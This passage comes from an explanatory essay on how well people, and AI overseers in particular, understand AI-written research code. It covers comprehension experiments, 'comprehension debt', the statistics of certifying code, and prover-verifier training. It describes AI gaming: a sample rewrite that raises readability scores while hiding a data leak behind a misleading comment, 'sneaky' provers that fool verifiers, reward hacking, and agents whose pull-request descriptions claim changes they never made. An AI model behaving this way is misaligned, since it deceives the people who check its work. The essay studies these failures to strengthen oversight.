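$$h \leftarrow h + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3$$

The coefficients *c* set the strength of each push. If two directions overlap, a push towards more comments may also change the names or the structure, so the researchers required the directions to be at right angles.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on three models with 13 to 15 billion parameters. As they increased the coefficients, the models became more likely to give the desired answer to questions such as whether a program had a high density of comments. They also assigned a relatively higher probability to the readable versions of programs. The models became less accurate on multiple-choice questions about which program was correct, but the decline was less than 1 percent at the strengths the researchers recommend.

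All of these measurements come from the models, and no human readers took part. The researchers decided in advance which properties count as readable. One of them, low cyclomatic complexity, had no clear relation to correct answers in the brain-scanning study. The method may be a practical way to give a particular reader more comments or simpler structure, but the experiments don't show that either would help that reader understand the code.

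### When the score rises and understanding does not

Even an honest score with some relation to understanding improves understanding much less than it improves itself. Suppose a team generates *n* versions of a program and keeps the one with the best score. If scores and understanding are normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, the expected gain in understanding is

$$\text{gain} = r \times m_n$$

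where *m*ₙ is the expected gain in the score, and both gains are in standard deviations. For five versions, *m* is 1.16. The meta-analysis by Muñoz Barón and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13, ignoring the sign, between Cognitive Complexity and correct answers. If the same correlation held among versions of one program, choosing the simplest of five would improve the score by 1.16 standard deviations and understanding by 0.15. With 100 versions, the gains would be 2.51 and 0.33.

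The formula assumes that the correlation survives the search. A model that receives a reward for its score may find changes that raise the score and have no connection with understanding, or that make understanding harder. Here is how a model might rewrite the leaking version of the training function to satisfy all three of Gao and colleagues' criteria:

```python
def train_step(model, train_data, test_data):
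    # Put the images on a common scale
    mean, spread = stats(test_data)
    total = sum_valid_errors(model, train_data, mean, spread)
    model.update(total)
    # Measure accuracy on new images
    return model.accuracy(test_data, mean, spread)
```

The function now has comments and a descriptive name for its main step. Its cyclomatic complexity has fallen from 3 to 1 because the loop and the `if` have moved into `sum_valid_errors`. Many readers would probably rate it higher than the original, and they could explain its general purpose more quickly. But they now have to open `sum_valid_errors` to see that training ignores images with large errors. The leak is still in the third line, and the comment about new images makes the accuracy figure seem more trustworthy than it is.

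## What people understand of code that an AI wrote for them

Whoever asked the AI for that rewritten function would seem the most likely person to notice the leak in it. Programmers who write their own code have to decide what each line should do, so researchers have mostly assumed that they understand it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) checked the 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues had surveyed and found none that tested people on their own code. Now that an AI can write the code, several teams have begun to run such tests.

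### Building a program with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on the language model GPT-4.1. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files and summarised its changes. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only short explanations or generic code of up to five lines, so its users had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

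The students had 50 minutes and did not know that a test would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Half of the questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. The others asked what a snippet was for, or how the website would behave if the snippet were different. Because each student's program was different, another language model, GPT-5.2, adapted the questions to it.

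Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions (p < 0.002). If scores are normally distributed, this gap puts the average chatbot user above nearly four in five agent users. Agent users did worse on every type of question except those about the effect of a change. Students could perhaps answer these by working through the snippet in front of them, even if they knew little about the rest of the program.

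Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their programs by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this. Agent users did slightly better on average despite their lower test scores, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to their starting with better programs. Both the quality of the first program and the comprehension score predicted success, and when the researchers controlled for the first program's quality, agent users did worse than the other students.

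That reversal is weaker evidence than the test scores. Agent users of all abilities produced good first programs, but chatbot users needed skill to do so. Among students whose first programs were equally good, the chatbot users therefore tended to be stronger programmers than the agent users. The researchers adjusted for scores on a web programming quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure all of the difference in skill.

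Balepur and colleagues also examined the 27 agent users' final code. Students understood their programs better when the JavaScript file had fewer lines, a smaller share of comments and a lower Halstead volume. The researchers suggest training agents to write simpler code. This may well help, but the result is exploratory, and longer programs also make the recall questions harder because students have more to remember. One student said comments had shown where to add new features, but that "having not fully reviewed the code" still made it hard to understand everything.

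### Faults in self-written, generated and unseen code

An overseer usually has to judge code without having written it or asked for it. Oertel and colleagues included this situation in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant received three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one without AI, solved another with a chat assistant running on the language model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and participants' solutions had to pass a set of tests.

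The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They might turn a plus into a minus or reverse a condition. Participants had to find the faults by reading, without running the code.

| | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
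| Time per fault found (adjusted) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues tested only the time per fault for statistical significance, so the differences in the share of faults found are descriptive. All three differences in time between conditions were significant. The difference between generated and unseen code was clear (p < 0.001), but the one between self-written and generated code was only just significant (p = 0.043), with a confidence interval that runs from a saving of about 1 percent to about 38 percent.

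Participants needed about ten minutes less to write a program with AI and only 30 seconds more to search it for faults. The time saved looks worthwhile for a single short method, although participants also missed 20 percent of the faults with AI, compared with 11.5 percent without it.

People found faults in their own code partly by remembering what they had written. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59 percent of the faults they found in self-written code and 34 percent of those in generated code. They could do this because the researchers planted the faults after the participants had finished. Memory would not expose a mistake that the AI had made at the start. If an assistant had written `stats(test_data)` in the first version of the training function, the user would remember that line and see no change. The experiment may therefore overstate how well people detect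 an AI's own mistakes in code they requested.

### Learning a library with AI help

An overseer has to know a library to judge whether a call to it is right. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a library while an AI helps them use it. They gave 52 developers, most with at least four years' experience, up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution.

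Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. According to the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, with the largest gap on the questions about errors. The difference in average scores was statistically significant (p = 0.010). The AI group had not been significantly faster at the coding task, partly because some people spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

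Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The quiz measured knowledge of the library rather than understanding of a particular program, so it doesn't show how well the AI group could have explained the code they submitted. But the results suggest that a developer who finishes a task with AI help may be less prepared to check the next program that uses the same library.

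### More mixed results

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster but Not Wiser* that AI help made no clear difference to understanding. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the existing code, such as which files a change would affect and what would happen if someone removed a block.

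With Copilot, the students worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Students whose performance improved most did not improve significantly more in comprehension than the others. The students always used Copilot second, when they already had half an hour's experience of the application. That experience may have raised their second scores enough to offset a loss of comprehension from using Copilot. With 15 students, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

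Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment with 21 people in which Alakmeh's team likewise found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. The team did find differences among the people who used AI, which an average for that whole group would conceal. Those it classed as "AI-steered" did well while they had the AI but struggled to explain what they had done or apply it to a new task.

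### Reading code with an AI assistant

In these experiments the AI helped to write code, but an overseer could instead ask an AI to explain existing code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students to read six Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines. The students could use the chatbot Gemini for three of the snippets. After each snippet, they answered four multiple-choice questions without AI. The code stayed on the screen, but a time limit discouraged them from rereading it from the start.

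The researchers measured effort with a method from research on distracted driving. A small motor on the participant's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the participant pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their attention is occupied. The researchers left out the periods when participants were typing, since typing could delay the button press.

| Measure | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
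|---|---|
| Felt effort (two questionnaires) | No significant difference |
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time during the quiz, after the AI was gone | 6.9% slower |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.22 compared with 3.23 |

White and colleagues conclude that using the AI adds a second task to reading, and that people don't notice the extra work. The data don't fully support the paper's title, because participants did not report that reading with AI felt easier. The questionnaires were also much less sensitive than the reaction test, with one set of answers per snippet, about 120 in all, compared with 8,048 responses in the reaction test.

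Switching between two screens is a less likely explanation for the slower reactions during the quiz. White and colleagues suspect that people who had relied on the AI had a weaker mental model and so had to work harder without it. But more effort can also mean more engagement. The scores can't show which explanation is right because the quiz was too easy. Participants got full marks on about half of the snippets in both conditions, which made it hard to detect any help or harm from the AI.

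### How the person engaged

Random assignment provides fairly good evidence that people tend to understand code better when they have to write it themselves. Balepur and colleagues chose who got the agent, and Oertel and colleagues compared the same people under different conditions. The evidence that some ways of using AI are better than others is weaker, because participants chose how to use it.

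Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone in the AI group and identified six patterns of use. Three patterns, which included handing the whole task to the assistant and repeatedly asking it to fix errors, had average quiz scores between 24 and 39 percent. The other three had averages between 65 and 86 percent. These users asked only about concepts, requested explanations together with code, or generated code first and then made sure they understood it. The group had only 26 people, so each average comes from only a few people.

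Other teams found similar associations:

- In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the seven agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the comprehension questions. The six who let changes through by simply sending the next prompt averaged 62 percent. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average for the chatbot group.
- In the study by Qiao and colleagues, students with higher comprehension went back to look at code they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others.
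- In the study by Oertel and colleagues, participants took longer to find faults if more of their final program came from the AI, or if their prompts copied more of the task description.

Stronger programmers may be more likely to work in these ways. The careful reviewers in Balepur's study had also scored higher on the quiz about web programming, 71 percent compared with 60. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises the same objection to Shen and Tamkin's patterns. It also describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI. The gains were mostly among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. That trial did not involve code, but it shows that AI help does not always reduce what people learn.

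Asking an AI to explain its code doesn't guarantee understanding either. In Balepur's study, the six students who asked the agent for explanations averaged 64 percent, the lowest of the four prompting styles. The nine who translated a requirement into programming terms before giving it to the agent, for example by naming the variable to display and where on the page it should go, averaged 74 percent, the highest. These students had already worked out part of the solution. In the study by White and colleagues, roughly a quarter of participants relied on the AI's explanation instead of reading the code. One of them reported missing "a lot of vital information that just reading the code would have imparted".

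People have some sense of how well they understand generated code. Agent users in Balepur's study recognised that their understanding was weaker but still preferred the agent. Participants in Oertel's study rated their own understanding from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with about 20 percent less time per fault. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their self-written and generated programs the same, so many didn't notice a difference or thought it too small to matter.

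None of these experiments gave identical code to both the person who had requested it and a stranger. Oertel and colleagues came closest, because the three programs came from the same set of simple tasks. They found that how much people understood depended heavily on how they had encountered the code. Readability scores and complexity metrics can't account for this, because they are the same for every reader.

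### From these experiments to an overseer

Most participants were students, and most programs were small. Oertel's tasks each required a single method, and Balepur's game fitted into three files. Even the application in Qiao's study, at 3,818 lines, is much smaller than many research projects. The gap in understanding between people who write code and people who receive it is probably wider for larger programs, because readers can't make sense of thousands of lines in a few minutes. Several of Oertel's participants expected this, but the experiments didn't test it.

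The AI systems were also weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are older models, and Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off to get faster answers. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B only the task description for the grade calculator, it failed all ten times, so participants had to find out what was wrong. A stronger model would usually succeed at once, which could leave its user with less reason to look at the code. It might also write code that is easier to follow because it is closer to what the user expects. Oertel and colleagues consider both effects possible.

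The most important difference between these people and an overseer who receives a finished experiment is that nearly all of them helped produce the code. They knew what they had asked for, saw the program being built and often had to fix it. The overseer is more like the participants who searched for faults in code they had not seen before. Those participants missed a third of the faults in a single method, even though they had a description of what it should do. An overseer may have more time and specialist knowledge than those participants, but will usually have far more code to read.

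### Comprehension debt

Outside the laboratory, teams increasingly accept code that nobody on the team can explain. Programmers call the result "comprehension debt" or "cognitive debt". Both terms extend the idea of technical debt, in which a team takes a shortcut now that creates extra work later. Here the shortcut is to skip understanding the code, and the extra work comes when someone has to change or repair it. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) credits the software developer Jason Gorman with the first term. Some writers use "comprehension debt" for one person's lack of understanding and "cognitive debt" for a whole team's.

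Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students who were building an app in teams over eight weeks. Some students accepted code they did not understand and got stuck when they had to change it later in the project. One found it hard to follow even the simplest syntax of the language. Others failed to notice wrong answers because they lacked the knowledge they had turned to the AI for. A few avoided the problem by rewriting generated code until they understood it. The diaries show how gaps in understanding build up, but they don't measure how common this is.

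Professionals describe the same thing on a larger scale. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, 15 of them at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. At another interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, which is 45 times the earlier rate.

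Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" only for understanding that people knowingly put off. Their interviewees put it off because the code works and studying it would delay everything else, or because deadlines leave no time. As one admitted, "It may eventually explode, but I have no choice". Some expect to have the AI fix any fault and to check the fix with tests. Others would keep the specification and the tests and have an AI regenerate the program when necessary, so that nobody needs to understand any particular version.

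One interviewee compared the situation to the arrival of compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Programmers distrusted them at first and checked their output, but most eventually stopped. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler starts from a program with an exact meaning, while a coding agent has to fill the gaps in a request written in ordinary language. Tests are supposed to make up for this, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. For example, a test that checks whether the training function runs and returns an accuracy figure would pass with or without the leak.

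The people surveyed were not very confident in these solutions either, even though they build such agents themselves. Only 54 percent rated handing maintenance back to the AI as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey, and 67 percent said the same of regenerating programs.

Many developers put off understanding AI-written code only where they think the stakes are low. Eleven of Oertel's participants were more comfortable leaving work to an AI when it was simple, not critical or easy to check. One said they accepted generated code as soon as the tests passed and called it "a problem for my future self".

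Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found that cognitive debt often goes unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, and comes to light when something breaks. One writer estimated that a ten-minute repair can take four hours when nobody understands the system. Some teams have responded with "comprehension gates", rules that nobody may add code to the shared program until they can explain it. People who write about a problem are likely to have experienced it, so the review can't show how widespread the debt is or whether the gates work.

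Comprehension debt also makes it harder to tell who understands a program. Companies have traditionally judged this by who wrote each part. A common measure, the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that such measures have become meaningless, because the person recorded as the author of AI-generated code may have studied it closely or never read it.

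Wheeler presents no new data, and Oertel's results suggest that Wheeler's conclusion is too strong. People who had produced code with an AI found a larger share of its faults than people searching code they had never seen. Being the recorded author is therefore still some evidence that a person understands the code, at least when that person had to get the program working. It is much weaker evidence when the person approved 20,000 lines without reading them.

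## What it would take to certify research code as understandable

If authorship records don't show who understands a program, an organisation could test people on it and certify the result. The certificate would have to specify the kind of reader, the time and tools they have, the questions they can answer about the code, and their error rate, so that others could check it. Certifying only that the code is "understandable" would be too vague, because understanding depends on who is reading and what they need to know.

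### The terms of a certificate

The table fills in these terms for an imaginary program that compares two ways of training an AI model.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Readers | Engineers with two years' experience of training models who did not work on this program |
| Time and tools | Two hours, with all the files, the data and the library documentation, but no AI assistant |
| Questions | Do both methods train on the same examples? Which runs does the program leave out of the average? What would have to change to add a third method? |
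| Error rate | At least 90 percent of such readers answer each question correctly |
| Version | The code, data and settings as they stood on a given day |

The questions matter most, because a certificate covers only what they test. The quiz that White and colleagues gave after each Java snippet is a useful model. Its four questions covered maintaining the code, summarising it, working through it mentally and describing its structure. The researchers designed them to require the understanding a developer needs to modify or extend the code. Readers had 2 to 3 minutes to answer.

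Many questions in earlier experiments were less demanding. Arvan and colleagues sorted 111 of them and found that 30 asked about features visible on the page, such as the number of loops. To find out which kinds of task are informative, they had five senior engineers rank eight snippets by difficulty. The engineers reached a consensus over three rounds, reading anonymous summaries of one another's views between rounds. The researchers then tested 44 students on the same snippets.

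The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the engineers' ranking best. Students' ratings and written summaries matched it weakly. Their results on questions about visible features were either unrelated or negatively related to it, so a certificate based on such questions would be little evidence that code is understandable.

Arvan and colleagues also argue that one piece of code can be easier to understand than another, but that the understandability of a single piece can't be expressed as a number. The certificate is compatible with this view because its error rate describes how often specific readers answer specific questions incorrectly.

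### Which measures could support the claim

| Measure | Applies to the named readers? | Covers the stated questions? | Gives an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity metrics | No | No | No |
| Readability models | Only if such readers supplied the ratings | No | No |
| Readers' own reports | Yes | No | No |
| Eye and brain recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Language models that predict readers' answers | Only after tests on such readers | Yes | Only an estimate |
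| Comprehension tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A score that is easy to compute could still replace a test if somebody showed that it reliably separates code these readers understand from code they don't. The best existing models are far from that reliable. Suppose readers understand half of all pieces of code, and a model misclassifies a third of the pieces they understand and a third of those they don't, which is close to the error rate of the best model that Scalabrino and colleagues trained. Out of 120 pieces, the model labels as understandable 40 of the 60 that readers understand and 20 of the 60 that they don't, so readers don't understand a third of the code it labels understandable.

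In general, if *b* is the share of code that readers don't understand and *e* is the model's error rate, then

$$\text{share of approved code not understood} = \frac{b\,e}{b\,e + (1-b)(1-e)}$$

With the same model, this share is about 5 percent if readers fail to understand a tenth of the code, and 67 percent if they fail to understand four-fifths of it. Judging how trustworthy the approvals are therefore requires knowing *b*, and finding *b* requires testing people on a sample of the code.

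### How many readers a certificate needs

Suppose that 29 qualified readers, working independently, all answer a question correctly. If only 90 percent of such readers could answer it, the chance of this result would be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

The chance would be even smaller if fewer than 90 percent could answer it. The result therefore supports, at 95 percent confidence, the claim that at least 90 percent of such readers would answer correctly. Supporting a stricter claim or allowing for a mistake requires many more people.

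| Claim about one question | Readers needed if none errs | Readers needed if one errs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% would answer correctly | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% would answer correctly | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% would answer correctly | 299 | 473 |

The test is also hard to pass. If 97 percent of readers can answer a question, the chance that 29 readers in a row answer it is only 41 percent. When 90 percent of readers can answer each of the ten questions on a certificate, fewer may be able to answer all ten. The share would be only 35 percent if success on one question were unrelated to success on another.

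The calculation assumes that the readers are a random sample of the people the certificate covers. Twenty-nine colleagues who learned the same library from the same tutorial may all share a misconception, or all lack one that is common elsewhere.

An organisation with three overseers would do better to test those three people than to rely on a claim about a wider population, because any of them could be among the 10 percent who fail. The test then samples questions instead of readers. By the same arithmetic, an overseer who correctly answers all 29 questions drawn at random from a large pool could probably answer at least 90 percent of the pool. But the pool contains only questions that somebody thought to ask, so it is unlikely to cover a flaw that nobody has noticed.

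### The cost at the speed of AI

Five minutes is a modest allowance for reading 40 lines and answering questions about them, since Scalabrino's participants took more than two minutes on average just to read a method. The upper figure that Lyu and colleagues heard for a week's changes was 20,000 lines, which would make 500 pieces of 40 lines and take each reader about 42 hours. Twenty-nine people would have to work full-time to certify one week's changes, and they would still have tested only the separate pieces, not how the pieces work together. Later edits to the code would put the certificate in doubt.

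Ordinary review needs only one or two readers and is already falling behind. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues about backlogs of pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 34 percent of developers had responded to the volume of AI-written changes by setting aside more time for review, and 38 percent had become more selective about which problems they commented on.

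A full certificate is therefore realistic only for small pieces of code that rarely change and that much else depends on. The program a laboratory uses to score all its models might qualify, but the script for a single experiment would not.

### What is different about research code

Unlike a self-contained snippet, research code often depends for its meaning on several files, a data set and a list of settings. In the data-leak example, even the correct version of the training function gives a misleading accuracy figure if another file has put the same images in both data sets. Readers could not discover this from the function alone, however carefully they read it.

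Much research code is written in notebooks, which combine code, text and results and let the user run blocks of code in any order. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming*, list hidden state among the resulting problems, meaning values left over from earlier steps that affect the results but do not appear in the text. If a researcher ran a block containing `rate = rate / 2` twice, the experiment used a quarter of the original rate, but a reader could understand the text perfectly and still think it used half.

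Chen and colleagues surveyed 57 scientists at the University of Hawai'i. A lack of comments made scientific code hard to understand, according to 44 of them, and 24 mentioned unexplained numbers written into the code. An AI can easily add comments, but readers can't learn from a comment which blocks somebody ran, or in what order.

Errors in research code are also often silent, because a faulty analysis usually produces a plausible number instead of crashing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from a study in which scientists assessed human and AI reviews of published papers. One manuscript reported 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into a part for fitting a model and a part for testing it. An AI reviewer found that the code instead made 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region. Finding the error required comparing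 the code with the paper, and someone who read only the code could have described it accurately without noticing a problem.

Researchers rarely check AI-written code in a way that would expose such errors. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task for which they had used AI. In 52.8 percent of accounts, the researcher ran the code to check it, but only 3 percent mentioned automated tests and 2 percent mentioned a review by someone else. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

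Asking an AI to explain its own code is a weak check. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) calls this circular, because the explanation comes from the same source as the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals read plain-language explanations of an AI's data analyses. They often missed critical flaws, even though the researchers had warned them repeatedly that the AI made mistakes and had asked them to look for some. Recognising many of the flaws took no technical knowledge.

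More formal aids can fail too. An assertion is a statement of what should be true at some point in a program, such as that no test image appears in the training data. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. The programmers accurately judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. An overseer who relies on AI-written assertions to understand a program may therefore accept false statements about it.

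A reader can know what every line does without knowing why the method works or how the trained model will behave. The code for training a model specifies how errors adjust millions or billions of numbers, but what the model learns also depends on the data, so reading the code does not reveal it. Lyu and colleagues describe a related problem with programs that call a model run by another company. When that company updates its model, the program can behave differently even if its own code, prompts and tools stay the same. A certificate for the code would still be accurate, but it would not cover the new behaviour.

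### Few studies of scientific or machine-learning code

Few researchers have tested how well people understand research code. The 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed mostly used Java, C and similar languages, while the scientists in Chen's survey mainly used Python and R. Chen and colleagues asked the scientists for their opinions and did not test how well they understood code.

Cabral, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Investigating the Impact of SOLID Design Principles on Machine Learning Code Understanding* that they had found no earlier studies of how people understand machine-learning code. They showed 100 data scientists code from a system that predicts when oil refineries will emit strong odours. About half saw the original code, and the rest saw a version reorganised according to the five SOLID design principles, one of which is that each part of a program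 should have a single job. The second group rated the code significantly easier to understand, but the experiment doesn't show whether they understood it better, because participants only rated its difficulty from "very hard" to "very easy".

At least one small test had come earlier, in *Static Analysis Driven Enhancements for Comprehension in Machine Learning Notebooks* (2023). Eight people carried out tasks on machine-learning notebooks, some undocumented and some with headings that a tool had added. They worked faster with the headings, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.106). *Make It Make Sense! Understanding and Facilitating Sensemaking in Computational Notebooks* (2023) describes a similar tool, which divides a notebook into sections like those of an e-book, and reports a study of it with 24 data science practitioners.

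These studies compare ways of presenting code. None measured how often qualified readers notice a statistical error in a full experiment, which is the figure that would be needed to certify research code.

### Code selected to pass

A measure that works on ordinary code may fail once authors write code to satisfy it, for example by adding blank lines to raise a readability score. Tests on code written before the measure was in use don't reveal this weakness, because good features tend to occur together in such code. Someone who takes the trouble to write accurate comments has probably also thought about the structure, but this may not hold when authors add comments for the score.

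Repeated attempts do similar damage even if the author has no idea how the measure works. Return to the model that errs on a third of each kind of code, and suppose that an AI may submit up to five versions of each piece. If the model's errors on different versions are independent and rewriting makes the code no clearer, a piece that readers don't understand gets through with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.87$$

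Nearly all the code that readers understand also passes. If they understand half the pieces, they don't understand about 47 percent of the approved code, compared with 50 percent before screening, so the screening achieves almost nothing.

A panel of people is harder to beat in this way. If 85 percent of readers can answer a question about a piece of code, the chance that all 29 readers on a panel can answer it is under 1 percent, and ten attempts with new readers each time would raise it to only about 9 percent. But an author who knows the questions in advance can write code that makes those answers clear and leaves everything else obscure.

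Lyu and colleagues interviewed engineers who had seen the same thing happen to tests of AI systems. One said developers optimised so deliberately for public tests that a test stopped being useful within about three months. Another described a model that scored highly because it had learned the scoring rules, but produced terrible results.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

A different approach is to train the AI so that its work is easy to check. The best-known experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), used school mathematics problems instead of code. The researchers first rewarded a language model only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was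 correct became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then set up a game in which a large model, the prover, wrote solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution so that it learned to recognise the misleading ones.

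The aim was to satisfy two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those a prover produces to fool it. A readability score tested only on ordinary code has not been tested for soundness.

Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If the result holds, training against a small model can also produce errors that people find harder to spot.

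The human part of this experiment comes close to the form of a certificate. It had a known group of readers, a fixed time, one question (is this solution correct?) and a measured error rate. But the method is difficult to transfer to research code for three reasons:

- The training needs an answer key, so that the researchers know which solutions deserve a reward. School problems have one, whereas people run experiments because they don't know the result.
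- The size of the verifier matters. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to read. Poor tuning may explain both failures.
- Clarity had a price, which the researchers call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, about 60 percent compared with 80 percent.

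Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove that tax by having one model solve the problem and a second "translator" model rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, while keeping the answer. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained to do both. However, the models were small, and no people tested whether the translations were easier to check.

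This division has an extra advantage for code, because a team could run the original and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results. A faithful translation would keep any flaw in the original, so the benefit depends on whether readers are more likely to notice the flaw in the translation.

Another possibility is to train models to write more like people. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model both for correct results and for output that a second model could not distinguish from human work. On a simple test, this almost eliminated reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. AI-written code that resembled human code might also be less likely to defeat measures that researchers had checked on human code. Such code could still be unclear, since people often misunderstand one another's code.

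### Flagging and comparing code

A measure that is too weak for a certificate can still help people decide where to look first. In the example with 120 pieces, the model rejects 40 that readers don't understand and 20 that they do. Two-thirds of the rejected code is hard for readers, compared with half of all the code, so reviewers who start there use their time better. This works only if somebody still reviews the rest.

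Reviewers already use simple signs of this kind. Most respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) set extra conditions before reviewing AI-written pull requests. About 65 percent postponed reviewing requests with vague or generic descriptions, and 51 percent postponed very large ones that the submitter had not split up. The description deserves checking too, because *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI agents sometimes describe changes they never made. Only 1.7 percent of requests had serious mismatches, but those took 3.5 times as long to be merged.

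Comparing two versions of a program is easier than certifying one, because the measure only has to rank them correctly. The models that De Silva and colleagues trained to make such comparisons still need the fairer test described earlier. Comparisons that use people are reliable but need many readers. If 90 percent of readers can answer a question about one version and 70 percent about the other, an experiment would need about 60 readers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many makes sense for a choice that affects many programs, such as the style in which a laboratory's AI writes all its code, but rarely for a single script.

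### Quizzing reviewers before approval

The most direct of the modest uses is to test the person about to approve the code. Teachers have long done something similar, and Oertel and colleagues mention several computing education studies that asked students questions about programs they had written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that reviewers want a closer link between AI-written code, human checking and responsibility for maintenance.

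Some existing tools test whether developers understand code. *PR Quiz*, by the GitHub user dkamm, uses AI to write a quiz about a pull request and can stop reviewers from deploying code they don't understand. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a tool that sends the changed lines to the language model Claude and requires developers to answer multiple-choice questions before a merge. There seem to be no published trials of either tool.

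The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), which gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used it with an "explanation gate" that blocked AI-written code until the participant had explained how it worked. A second language model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and let the code through at 3 or above. A score of 3 required explaining how the parts affect one another.

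Afterwards, Sankaranarayanan removed the AI and broke each program by deleting the code for undoing failed enrolments and waiting for the database to respond. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the program.

| | No AI | AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
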